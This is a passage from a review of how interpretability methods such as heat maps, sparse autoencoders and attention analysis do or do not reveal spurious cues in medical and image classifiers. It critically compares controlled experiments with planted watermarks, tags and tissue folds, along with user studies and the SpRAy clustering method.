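The team first used the catalogue to audit a classifier that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. They used integrated gradients to score how much each feature contributed to the classifier's output. When they switched off the five highest-scoring features, the classifier changed its label from tumour to normal on more than 80% of the patches it had called tumour. Of the two most influential features, one corresponded to tumour cells and the other to tumour cells mixed with immune cells. The audit found no confound, a result that researchers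 seldom publish, but it covered only the most influential features and could have missed a hospital signature spread thinly over hundreds of others.

In the experiment on artifacts, the researchers planted the confound themselves. They found five features for tissue folds, and switching off two of them removed the folds from over 80% of the regenerated pictures. They trained a tumour classifier on data in which folds occurred with normal tissue, and tested it on data in which folds occurred with tumours. The classifier detected 99.0% of tumours in validation data with the original pattern, but only 61.2% in the test data. Switching off the fold features in the test data, with no retraining, raised this to 95.0%.

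The recovery shows that the classifier had used the folds and that these features carry most of the cue, but it doesn't establish that the repaired classifier is accurate. In training, a patch without a fold was more likely to be a tumour, so making every patch look unfolded pushes the classifier towards answering "tumour". A classifier that had learned only the folds would then call every patch a tumour, including the healthy ones. This one had clearly learned more, since it still found 61.2% of tumours when the folds suggested healthy tissue, but how much the repair helped depends on how many healthy patches it wrongly flagged afterwards.

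Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also had the advantage of knowing what to look for. A tissue fold is a known artifact with a recognizable shape, and a pathologist can confirm it at a glance. An SAE helped far less with the small differences between scanners in EXPOSE, which are more typical of the hospital signatures that de Jong and colleagues measured.

### Does the scanner signature fade in later layers?

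*Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024) appears to contradict the finding that pathology models retain the scanner signature. The researchers trained a separate SAE on each of the 12 layers of PLUTO, a model built by their employer, PathAI. They compared the SAE features with the colours in each image and with counts of five cell types.

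In the first six layers, the features mostly followed colour. Features that followed cell types emerged later, and the one for plasma cells, a type of immune cell, did not appear until layer 10. In each layer, Le and colleagues picked the feature that best matched each cell type and measured how much its activation differed between images from one scanner, the GT450, and images from all the other scanners. The gap, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread), was moderate in the early layers and close to zero in the last one. They conclude that the model becomes robust to the type of scanner.

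The measurement supports a narrower claim, because it covers only five of 3,072 features, all chosen for how well they track cells. It is encouraging that a plasma-cell feature responds equally on different scanners, but other features in the last layer could still identify the scanner. Le and colleagues found features in that layer that responded to blur, marker ink and leftover stain. In the early layers, no feature matched the cell counts well. The features selected there probably followed colour, which differs between scanners, so the comparison across layers is partly between different kinds of feature.

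The results of de Jong and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Le and colleagues, because a foundation model can represent the scanner and also represent cells in a way that hardly depends on it. A classifier that can use the whole embedding might rely on the scanner, a risk that using only the cell features would avoid. *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, a later version of the study by Le and colleagues, repeats the conclusion about scanners and adds that SAE features do not yet separate concepts completely.

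### An attention head fixed on corner text

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) make the most ambitious claim for internal analysis in this area. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, they report that a component of a chest X-ray model responds to text in the corner of the film, and that testing the model's outputs does not reveal this component. They conclude that auditing a model's mechanisms finds what behavioural testing cannot.

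A vision transformer divides an image into small squares and combines information from them layer by layer. It does this with *attention heads*, each of which calculates a weight for every square that determines how much of that square's information it passes on. Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined all 144 heads of ViT-Base, a widely used model that divides each image into 196 squares. On the first X-ray they looked at, which had the text "D CLINO" in the top left corner, one head in layer 8 put 34.6% of its weight on a single square containing that text. No other head put more than 12.4% on any one square.

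They ran the head on 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection and called its behaviour spurious when the average weight on the corner was more than twice the average weight on the middle of the image. The head met this criterion on 123 of the X-rays (62%), and on 79% of 200 X-rays from the NIH collection. Two other vision transformers had heads that behaved similarly.

To test whether the text was responsible, they used software to paint over the corner with an imitation of the surrounding tissue. The weight on the corner fell in 158 of the 200 X-rays. In the 123 affected ones, the weight on the lungs rose by half on average, and in the others it stayed the same. Covering the corner with a plain grey square instead increased the weight there. The head therefore seems to respond to strong local contrast, which text provides, rather than to text itself.

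The evidence so far is sound, but it concerns only where the head gets its information. To study what diagnoses depend on, Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the same head in two ViT classifiers that others had fine-tuned on chest X-rays.

| Classifier and heads switched off | Diagnoses changed, affected X-rays | Diagnoses changed, other X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Five findings, one head | 4.9% | 5.2% |
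| Pneumonia only, one head | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Five findings, three heads | 9.8% | 11.7% |

If the classifiers relied on the head for information from the corner, switching it off should have changed more diagnoses among the affected X-rays. None of the three comparisons showed a significant difference. Muhumuza and Kalenzi think this is because many heads carry the information about the text, so removing one or even three leaves enough copies for the classifier to work as before.

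The experiment does not rule out redundancy of this kind, which does occur in transformers. But the results are just what one would expect if the classifiers did not use the corner text, and several details favour that simpler explanation. ViT-Base had been trained on ordinary photographs, not X-rays, when the researchers found the head, so it could not have learned to associate a hospital's text with a disease. A head that responds to small, sharp details far from the centre could help recognise objects in photographs, and on an X-ray the sharpest such detail is often a label.

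Muhumuza and Kalenzi also trained the model further on 200 X-rays and found that the share of spurious cases rose from 61.5% to 62.5%. They suggest that training may have entrenched the shortcut. The increase is two X-rays, and the average ratio of corner weight to lung weight fell from 35.6 to 29.2 over the same training. A head that makes no difference to the diagnosis would also change little during training, because changing it would not reduce the loss.

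The test with three heads adds less evidence than it seems to, because the two extra heads were chosen for their fairly concentrated attention, and nobody had shown that they focused on the corner. Switching off more heads is also a hard way to refute the argument from redundancy, since each failure to find an effect can be taken as a sign that more copies remain. With one head switched off, the first classifier changed its diagnosis on only ten X-rays, six of them affected and four not, so a modest effect of the text could have gone undetected.

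The study also does not compare internal analysis with behavioural testing. Switching off a head, the test that found nothing, is itself internal analysis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi could have run a behavioural test with the images in which they had painted over the text, but they recorded only the attention weights and not the diagnoses.

Running those images through the two classifiers would largely decide between the explanations. The test would need a control, such as painting over an equally large area elsewhere, for the same reason that DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches as well as markers. If removing the text changed no more diagnoses than the control did, the classifiers would not depend on the text, however many heads respond to it. If it changed more, the classifiers would depend on the text, and redundancy would be a good explanation for why switching off the heads had not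 revealed this.

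## Controlled experiments: do heat maps respond to a planted confound?

Muhumuza and Kalenzi could not tell whether corner text affected a diagnosis, partly because nobody knew in advance what their classifiers relied on. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by planting a confound themselves. They add a mark mostly to images of one class, train a model, and confirm that it uses the mark by testing it on images where the mark no longer correlates with the class. They also train a clean model on the same images with that correlation removed. If heat maps highlight the mark as strongly for the clean model as for the first model, a highlighted mark is not evidence of a shortcut. A case study normally has only one model, so this comparison isn't possible.

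Bastings and colleagues planted invented words in film reviews and measured how often each attribution method found a word that the model used. The image experiments also check whether a method highlights a mark that the model never learned to use as a cue.

### The horse pictures

In the best-known example of a heat map exposing a confound, the confound was not planted. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the small edge patterns in a picture and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a neural network pretrained on a much larger collection. They were about equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 80.5% for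 the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

The researchers made heat maps with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes the classifier's output score backwards step by step, dividing each unit's share among the inputs that produced it, until every pixel has a share. The pixels' shares add up to the original score. On one photograph, the network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and the people who built and used the benchmark had missed it. Some of the same researchers had already used LRP to look for flaws in this data set (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015, *Analyzing Classifiers*).

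Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from the pictures. The Fisher vector classifier no longer classified them as horses, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture a horse.

The edits leave little doubt that the classifier used the tag, but later accounts often credit the heat map instead. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites the case to argue that explanations can sometimes reveal such misbehaviour "from a single test image". *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a different neural network trained on the same benchmark, and treats high relevance on a watermark as confirmation that this network had also learned to rely on it.

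That inference is sound only if the watermark would have stayed dark in the heat map of a classifier that did not rely on it. The original study offers some support, because the network's map did not highlight the watermark. But the two models differed in design and training data, and the researchers used different LRP rules for each. Any of these differences could have made the watermark brighter in one map than in the other.

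### One watermark, three kinds of training

In February 2026, Clark and colleagues published a controlled comparison, which the work on the horse pictures had lacked. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the *confounded* version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top of the picture. In the *balanced* version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it. The third version had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested every network on all three versions.

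| Training data | AUROC, confounded test | AUROC, balanced test | AUROC, no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The top row shows that the confounded models used the watermark as a shortcut. They had the highest held-out AUROC, but it fell by 0.13 when the watermark stopped predicting the class. The balanced models' AUROC was about the same on all three tests.

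Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods to each model. Two were versions of LRP, called LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, which differ in how they divide the score at each step. The others were integrated gradients, its close relative Gradient SHAP, and Deconvolution, which runs the network's layers in reverse. The researchers ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a class and used only the size of its score:

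relative importance = average score of the watermark's pixels ÷ average score of all pixels

A value of 1 means that the watermarked area is no more important than the rest of the picture. These are the averages for pictures of dogs:

| Method | Confounded model, watermark absent | Confounded model, watermark present | Balanced model, watermark present | Never-watermarked model, watermark present |
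|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.04 | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.11 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.11 | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.15 | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.00 | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |

The heat maps give the watermark up to twice the average importance in the confounded models, but nearly as much in the balanced models, where it doesn't predict the class, and more in models trained without watermarks. A developer who saw only the confounded models' maps would wrongly conclude that the methods work.

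Clark and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in relative importance (R²) was explained by the presence of a watermark in the picture and by the model's training. The watermark explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Training explained only 2% to 3%, although the difference between confounded and balanced training was statistically significant for every method.

The figure of 2 to 3% slightly understates how much information the maps contain, because it includes pictures without the watermark, whose maps look almost the same for both kinds of model. For the watermarked pictures alone, the published means and standard errors imply that training explains about 9% to 19% of the variation. Someone who knew the typical scores for both kinds of model could then guess the kind of model from the map of one watermarked picture and be right about two times in three. That estimate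 is optimistic, because the published scores are averages over five networks, and a developer with one suspect model has no typical scores to compare it with.

The maps also did not highlight the absence of a watermark, which was half of the shortcut. In the confounded data, the watermark always appeared in the same place, so an empty space there was as good a sign of a cat as a watermark was of a dog. An ideal map of a confounded model would highlight that space on unwatermarked pictures too, but the scores there were close to 1.

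### Bright pixels and sharp edges

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect *salience*, or how much a structure stands out in the picture, regardless of what the model has learned. To support this, they ran a Laplace filter on the same pictures. This standard edge detector compares each pixel with its four neighbours and involves no trained model. On watermarked pictures of dogs, the filter gave the watermark a relative importance of 1.58, close to the values from most of the attribution methods for the balanced models. Its output also looked much like the heat maps.

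In another experiment, the researchers stored the same pictures with the brightness scale reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, and trained new models. These performed almost exactly as before, with an AUROC of 0.922 on confounded pictures and 0.782 on balanced ones. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, even in models that relied on it. Integrated gradients did the same in the confounded and balanced models. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present.

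For integrated gradients, the reversal comes from multiplying by each pixel's distance from the baseline, which was zero here. A pale watermark is far from zero on the usual scale but close to zero on the reversed scale, so a developer could make the evidence for a real shortcut stronger or weaker by changing how a file stores brightness.

The team also tested a confound that wasn't confined to one part of the image. They described each pixel in 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. Models trained on this version had an AUROC of 0.968 on pictures with the same confound and 0.643 on pictures where lightness was no longer correlated with class, a much bigger drop than the watermark caused. The team then measured the share of importance that fell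 on the lightness values.

With four of the five methods, the share of importance given to lightness rose for lightened pictures and fell for darkened ones, regardless of the model's training data. Deconvolution gave lightness slightly more importance on both darkened and lightened pictures for models trained on confounded data, and showed no such difference for the other models. A user would want this behavior, but in the watermark experiment deconvolution was no better than the other methods at separating confounded from balanced models.

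The claim that the maps depend on the picture and hardly at all on the model is slightly overstated. The never-watermarked models had the highest scores, and their AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.847 on the confounded pictures. The unfamiliar watermark therefore did change their outputs, and a map that highlights it may describe those outputs correctly. In a comparison of these models with the balanced ones, training explained 10 to 33% of the variation in relative importance. The balanced models may also depend on the watermark harmlessly, using its pixels to subtract it from the animal underneath, which would make it a suppressor. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that what a model has learned affects the maps somewhat. Their result is still a problem for anyone using the maps to find shortcuts, because a model can react to a mark or cancel it out without treating it as a sign of the class.

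They tested one small type of network with the methods' default settings. Larger pretrained networks, which most medical studies use, might behave differently.

### Marks planted in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in an earlier experiment, *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and planted one of three marks in positive films: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those from dirt in the scanner, or a slanting dark area across the bottom. The mark appeared on 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive films and on none of the negative ones. Held-out AUROC rose with the percentage and almost reached 1 when every positive film had the mark.

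The researchers applied five explanation methods to a standard network, ResNet50. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that draws an explanatory map for each disease and bases its prediction on that map alone. Their main measure was the share of the mark's pixels that appeared among the 10% most important pixels of the film. A random map would score 0.1.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP estimates a feature's contribution by adding the feature to many combinations of other features and averaging the change in the output. The version in this study, which works on whole patches of the image, found the tag extremely well, probably because the tag fitted inside a patch, but had trouble with the thin lines. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, scored about the same whether or not the training films had contained the mark. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking ordinary networks,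 and say both SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour.

The word "reliably" applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The experiment scored methods only on films where adding or removing the mark reversed the prediction, up to 100 films per test. This sensible precaution ensured that the mark mattered, but it also meant that a behavioural test had already found the shortcut before anybody looked at a map. The experiment shows that some methods can point to a mark that decides the diagnosis, but it provides much less evidence about how often they point to marks that don't.

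The models trained without marks were meant to provide that check, and Sun and colleagues expected an ideal method to score zero on them. But the same selection applied, so the study counted only films on which an unfamiliar mark had reversed the prediction. A map that highlighted the mark on those films would be correct, so the criticism of Guided Backpropagation may have been too harsh. Balanced models would have tested for false alarms more fairly, but the study had none.

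Their other measure has a similar weakness. It compares the maps of a film with and without the mark and scores methods higher if their maps change, but an edge detector's output would change too.

### Comparing maps across models

If most of a heat map reflects the picture rather than the model, comparing several models on the same pictures can help. Anything that is marked as important only because it is bright should appear in all the maps. Achara and colleagues use this idea in OSCAR, which ranks image regions for a suspect model, a balanced model and a model trained to recognise the suspected attribute. OSCAR takes the rankings from the suspect and attribute models, removes from each whatever the balanced model's ranking can predict, and correlates the remainders.

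For the suspect models, which used sex or gender as a shortcut, this partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97 across face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. When the researchers added training images that broke the pattern, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces, and accuracy in the worst-served group improved. A single map in Clark and colleagues' experiment did not provide a graded signal like this.

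The high correlations came from an extreme case. Of the 10,000 X-rays used to train the suspect model, all but 50 showed either a woman with fluid around the lungs or a man without it. Learning the diagnosis from these X-rays was almost the same task as learning the patient's sex, so one would expect the suspect model and the sex model to rank regions alike. In Clark and colleagues' confounded data, 20% of the pictures were exceptions to the planted pattern. OSCAR's correlations fall as exceptions become more common, so a moderate shortcut would be harder to distinguish from no shortcut.

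Achara and colleagues also used a linear probe to predict sex from the embeddings of X-ray models. Its AUROC was 0.924 for one suspect model and 0.909 for that model's balanced counterpart, so it hardly distinguished a model with a strong shortcut from one without. The region rankings did distinguish the two models. The researchers then reduced the influence of the regions that OSCAR linked to the shortcut. For one face classifier, accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75%, but it stayed at 21% on average when they shuffled the region scores. For X-rays, the gains were small or absent (26% to 30% for one network and 35% to 33% for another), perhaps because signs of sex are spread over much of the chest.

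Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, measured how much information heat maps contain about a shortcut, whether or not people can see that information. They planted a small square, a vertical stripe or faint noise over the whole picture as the shortcut in images of simple drawn shapes. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a heat map which kind of model it came from, and tested the classifier on maps from 60 models left out of its training.

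The classifier was right 80% of the time for the square, 83% for the stripe and 72% for the noise, where guessing would give 50%. Cardozo and colleagues report that people often could not see the differences it used. Of the two other kinds of explanation they tested, influential training examples scored 80 to 89%, and a method that extracts named concepts from the model scored 71 to 74%. The maps clearly contain some information about the model, which fits the modest difference between confounded and balanced models in Clark and colleagues' data. But to train such a classifier, a developer needs dozens of models already known to have the shortcut.

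### A mark that appears only at test time

Another design ensures that the model could not have learned the mark. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, trained models on clean data and added a misleading feature, correlated with the right answer, only to the test data. For example, they trained a network to tell circles from squares, then put a bright pixel in the top left corner of every test picture of a square. In a text task, where sentences counted as positive if they contained "apple" or "banana", they inserted "peach" into 95% of the positive test sentences.

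Tan and colleagues use the term *explanatory inversion* for an explanation that reasons backwards from the output, crediting a feature because it accompanies the prediction and not because it produced it. They measure it with

inversion score = √[(R² + (1 − F)²) ÷ 2]

R is the correlation between changes in a feature's importance and changes in the output. F is high when removing the features with the most importance changes the output most. For SHAP on the shape pictures, R was 0.174 and F was 0.368, which gives a score of 0.464. With the bright pixel added, the score rose to 0.628. LIME's score rose from 0.538 to 0.621, and integrated gradients' score rose from 0.440 to 0.544. In the text task, SHAP's score rose from 0.609 to 0.708, but LIME's barely changed.

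The example maps show several methods highlighting the added pixel, which would be a false alarm if the network ignored it. The scores are weaker evidence of false alarms, because the inversion score also rose for *occlusion*, another method in the study, from 0.456 to 0.584. Occlusion hides part of the input and records how much the output changes, so it would give the pixel no importance if the pixel had no effect on the output. Either the network reacted to the unfamiliar pixel, as Clark and colleagues' never-watermarked models reacted to the watermark, or the score reflects something other than false importance.

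The score may be unreliable. R penalises a method when its importance values follow the output, though accurate values often should. F can be low for a perfectly accurate map if no single pixel has much effect. Tan and colleagues also propose a correction that reduces the importance of any feature whose score is unstable under small changes to the input. It lowered the scores themselves in nearly every test, but it reduced the extra inversion caused by the added feature by only 1.8 percentage points on average.

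### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once we set the designs side by side.

| Study | How the mark went with the class in training | What the researchers scored | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | On 80% of one class and 20% of the other | Size of importance, ignoring its sign | Balanced and never-watermarked models |
| Sun and colleagues | On 20 to 100% of one class and none of the other | Most important 10% of pixels | Models trained without the mark |
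| Achara and colleagues | 99.5% of images fitted the pattern | Ranking of regions over a whole test set | Balanced model and attribute model |
| Tan and colleagues | Absent | Inversion score | Same model, mark absent |

Sun and colleagues tested whether a map highlights a mark that decides the prediction. Clark and colleagues' maps would pass that test with the usual brightness scale, since the watermark stood out in every confounded model. But a highlighted mark in those maps doesn't show that the model learned it as a cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) had already reported negative results for gradient-based maps of hand and knee X-rays.

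The methods also differ, even when both are called SHAP. Sun and colleagues' SHAP hides patches of the image and measures the change in output, while Clark and colleagues' Gradient SHAP uses gradients and the distance from a baseline. Brightness directly affects the Gradient SHAP calculation but affects patch-based SHAP only through the model's response, so patch-based SHAP may well be less prone to highlighting a mark just because it is bright.

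Ignoring the sign of the scores could also hide a difference between models. If a watermark has four pixels, they might contribute +3, +3, +2 and +2 to the score for "dog" in a shortcut model, and +3, −3, +2 and −2 in a balanced model that cancels the watermark out. The signed totals are 10 and 0, but without the signs both are 10. Clark and colleagues' results therefore do not rule out that signed maps would separate the two models better. Signs would not help with the never-watermarked models, however, if an unfamiliar mark happens to push their outputs in one direction.

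The choice of comparison matters more than any of this. The confounded models gave the watermark slightly more importance than a balanced model did, as they should, but less than a model that had never seen a watermark. A developer who used the latter as the clean reference would have drawn the wrong conclusion. OSCAR uses a balanced reference and averages over a whole test set, which makes small differences visible.

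These differences do not fully explain the conflicting results. Sun and colleagues did not test patch-based SHAP or Attri-Net on a balanced model, and Clark and colleagues did not test either method. Running both methods on the cat and dog models, with signed heat maps, would show whether their good results hold up under a proper check for false alarms.

For now, a developer who sees a hospital tag highlighted on a heat map has a reason to test it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a tag by cutting it out and pasting it elsewhere. Training a balanced model for comparison is slower and requires the developer to already suspect the tag and know which images have it.

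## Finding a confound nobody suspected: user studies and automated searches

A developer who suspects a hospital tag can cut it out of the films or train a balanced model for comparison, but neither check helps someone who hasn't noticed the tag. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, which a hospital will soon start using. She doesn't know that the network relies on a tag in the films. The study tests whether explanations of the network's predictions would alert her.

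### Three measures for three planted signals

Adebayo's team used three tasks: estimating bone age from X-rays of children's hands, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. For each task, they trained networks on images after adding a signal to one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

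They first had to establish which networks relied on the signal. For this they defined a *spurious score*. Take the unmarked images that a network assigns to any class except the marked one, add the signal to each, and count how many switch to the marked class:

spurious score = images that switch ÷ images tested

If adding the tag switches the network's prediction to "before puberty" for 180 of 200 hand X-rays, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network confounded if it scored above 0.85, and clean only if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. This behavioural test gave them a known answer against which to judge the explanations. It also makes false alarms easier to recognise than in the cat and dog experiment by Clark and colleagues, where a watermark changed the outputs of models trained without one.

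The study then makes three comparisons. The *known-signal measure* compares a confounded network's explanation of a marked image with an ideal explanation that assigns all importance to the signal. The *cause-for-concern measure* compares a confounded network's explanations of unmarked images with a clean network's. If they look alike, the engineer could not detect the confound from them. The *false-alarm measure* compares the two networks' explanations of marked images, and one version of it compares the clean network's explanation with the ideal one.

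For heat maps, the researchers measured likeness with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are some of the results for the tag:

| Task and heat map | Confounded network and ideal map, marked images | Clean network and ideal map, marked images | Confounded and clean networks, unmarked images |
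|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Hands, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Hands, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Dogs, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Heat maps of confounded networks highlighted the tag fairly well, but so did heat maps of clean networks. With the plain gradient, the clean dog networks' maps were even closer to the ideal than the confounded networks' maps. The maps mostly failed to reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. On the hand X-rays, the confounded networks' maps had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.21 with the ideal.

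Adebayo and colleagues also say the maps give no conclusive warning on unmarked images, but their figures support this less clearly. On their scale, a similarity of 0.35 to 0.42 is weak, so most maps from the confounded and clean networks looked different. However, two clean networks trained from different starting points might differ just as much, and the measures don't include that comparison. In any case, the engineer has only one network, so she could not see the difference.

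TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to concepts the user names, raised fewer false alarms. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were six regions a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When the researchers added the tag or the stripes, the scores showed that the confounded networks relied on them and the clean ones did not, but the method missed the blur. With only the six anatomical concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish confounded networks from clean ones, so a user who had not thought of the tag would have seen nothing unusual.

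The team also ranked training images by their influence on a prediction. For a marked test image, the most influential training images included more marked ones if the network was confounded, and this held for all three signals, including the blur. But the user has to choose a marked test image and notice what the top training images share. A common quality check, the share of top training images that belong to the test image's true class, could mislead here because it rose in confounded networks. Every tagged training film shows a child before puberty, so a network that matches films by their tags also tends to match them by class and appears more trustworthy.

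### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

The measures show what explanations contain but not what people notice in them, so Adebayo's team asked 200 people to judge networks that recognised dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The researchers warned only a randomly chosen group that the network might rely on spurious signals.

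Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and explained why. Some saw heat maps made with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many slightly noisy copies of an image. Others saw TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the network's predictions. The median ratings were as follows:

| What participants saw | Clean network, no warning | Confounded network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Confounded network, warning |
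|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no kind of explanation led participants to reject the confounded networks conclusively. With a warning, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected them. Adebayo and colleagues find the second result more surprising, because the other participants had been warned and still did not reject the networks.

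The medians allow a milder reading, though on a five-point scale they are too coarse to settle the question. Even without a warning, people who saw heat maps or TCAV scores rated the confounded network one point below the clean one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two equally. The explanations may have made some participants uneasy. For TCAV, the warning lowered both ratings by a point and left the gap unchanged, so it may have made people more sceptical in general without making them better at telling the networks apart.

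Participants were also asked for a recommendation, which is not quite the same as looking for a flaw. Someone might notice a strange stripe in a heat map and still recommend a network that gets the breeds right. Most participants were not specialists, either. A radiologist who knows what belongs in an X-ray might do better with medical images, or might explain away an odd highlight as a subtle sign of disease.

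Other user studies reached similar conclusions, according to Adebayo and colleagues' review of earlier work. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) showed people simple linear models of house prices and their coefficients, but participants still struggled to spot the models' mistakes. The coefficients of a linear model describe its calculation exactly, so even a perfectly accurate explanation can fail to help a person find an error. In a large study of image classifiers, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found heat maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) reported that heat maps improved people's understanding of a classifier but did little to help them predict its answers on new images.

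### Traces that people cannot see

In their reply to Adebayo's study, Cardozo and colleagues distinguish what an explanation contains from what a person sees in it. They also criticise the similarity measures, which they tested on artificial heat maps for a toy task. On the known-signal measure, perfect maps scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965. On the cause-for-concern measure, perfect maps scored 0.991 and noise scored 0.996. Moderate or high similarity therefore means little unless we know what useless maps would score on the same images.

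Their own test replaces the person with a trained classifier. On simple drawn shapes, the classifier distinguished heat maps of confounded networks from those of clean ones 72 to 83% of the time. On computer-generated three-dimensional shapes, it was right about 99 to 100% of the time. It did nearly as well on the three-dimensional images that had no mark and did not belong to the marked class, although a person would see nothing unusual in those heat maps.

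That last result seems too good. Such images contain no planted stripe for a network to respond to, so ideal heat maps would be the same whether or not the network relies on one. Cardozo and colleagues confirmed this with their artificial maps, on which the classifier scored 49%. Its near-perfect score on real maps must therefore come from some other trace of how the networks were trained. The team suggests that a shortcut can change how a network processes unrelated classes. That is possible, but the classifier only had to tell one training recipe from another, so any consistent difference between the recipes would have been enough.

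The reply shows that explanations can differ systematically between confounded and clean networks even when people see no difference. But it does not help the engineer with the knee X-rays, who has only one network and no others on which to train such a classifier. In the published experiments, each classifier was also trained and tested on the same kind of mark. A test closer to the engineer's problem would train the classifier on networks that rely on a square and test it on networks that rely on a stripe. If the classifier still worked, it could serve as a general test for shortcuts nobody had thought of.

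### Sorting the heat maps of a whole data set

Automated searches reduce how much a person has to inspect. One method cuts images into segments, groups similar segments, and tests each group as a TCAV concept, so nobody has to name the concepts in advance. Adebayo and colleagues tried the cutting step on their marked images. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

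A more widely used method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), sorts heat maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in their study of the horse pictures. It helps find marks that appear in only a few images, which a person browsing through maps one at a time can easily miss. If 1% of the images have such a mark, a random sample of 50 contains none of them about 60% of the time.

Delzer and Bender set out the steps. The analyst makes a heat map for every image in a class, usually with layer-wise relevance propagation, and often shrinks the maps to save time and smooth out small differences. Software then compares the maps in pairs:

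similarity = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² ÷ 2σ²)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are two maps written as lists of numbers, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls as the maps differ more. Identical maps have a similarity of 1. The software keeps the similarities between near neighbours, sets the rest to zero, and arranges them in a table S. It then computes

L = I − D⁻¹S

where I is the identity matrix and D records each map's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues supply a few coordinates for each map, and maps that belong to the same tight group get similar coordinates.

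For example, suppose two maps highlight a copyright tag, two others highlight a horse, and the pairs have nothing in common. L then has two eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, which we can write as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Each map's coordinates are its entries in these two vectors, so both tag maps are at (1, 0) and both horse maps are at (0, 1). Real maps never separate this perfectly, but the groups are often still visible in a two-dimensional plot of the coordinates.

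In the last step, a person looks at images from each group, works out what they have in common, and decides whether that is a sound basis for the prediction. Delzer and Bender illustrate this with a set of handwritten digits in which half of the zeros are red and all the other digits are white. The maps for the zeros form two clear groups, one in which the network relied on colour and one in which it relied on shape.

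### Four medical tasks

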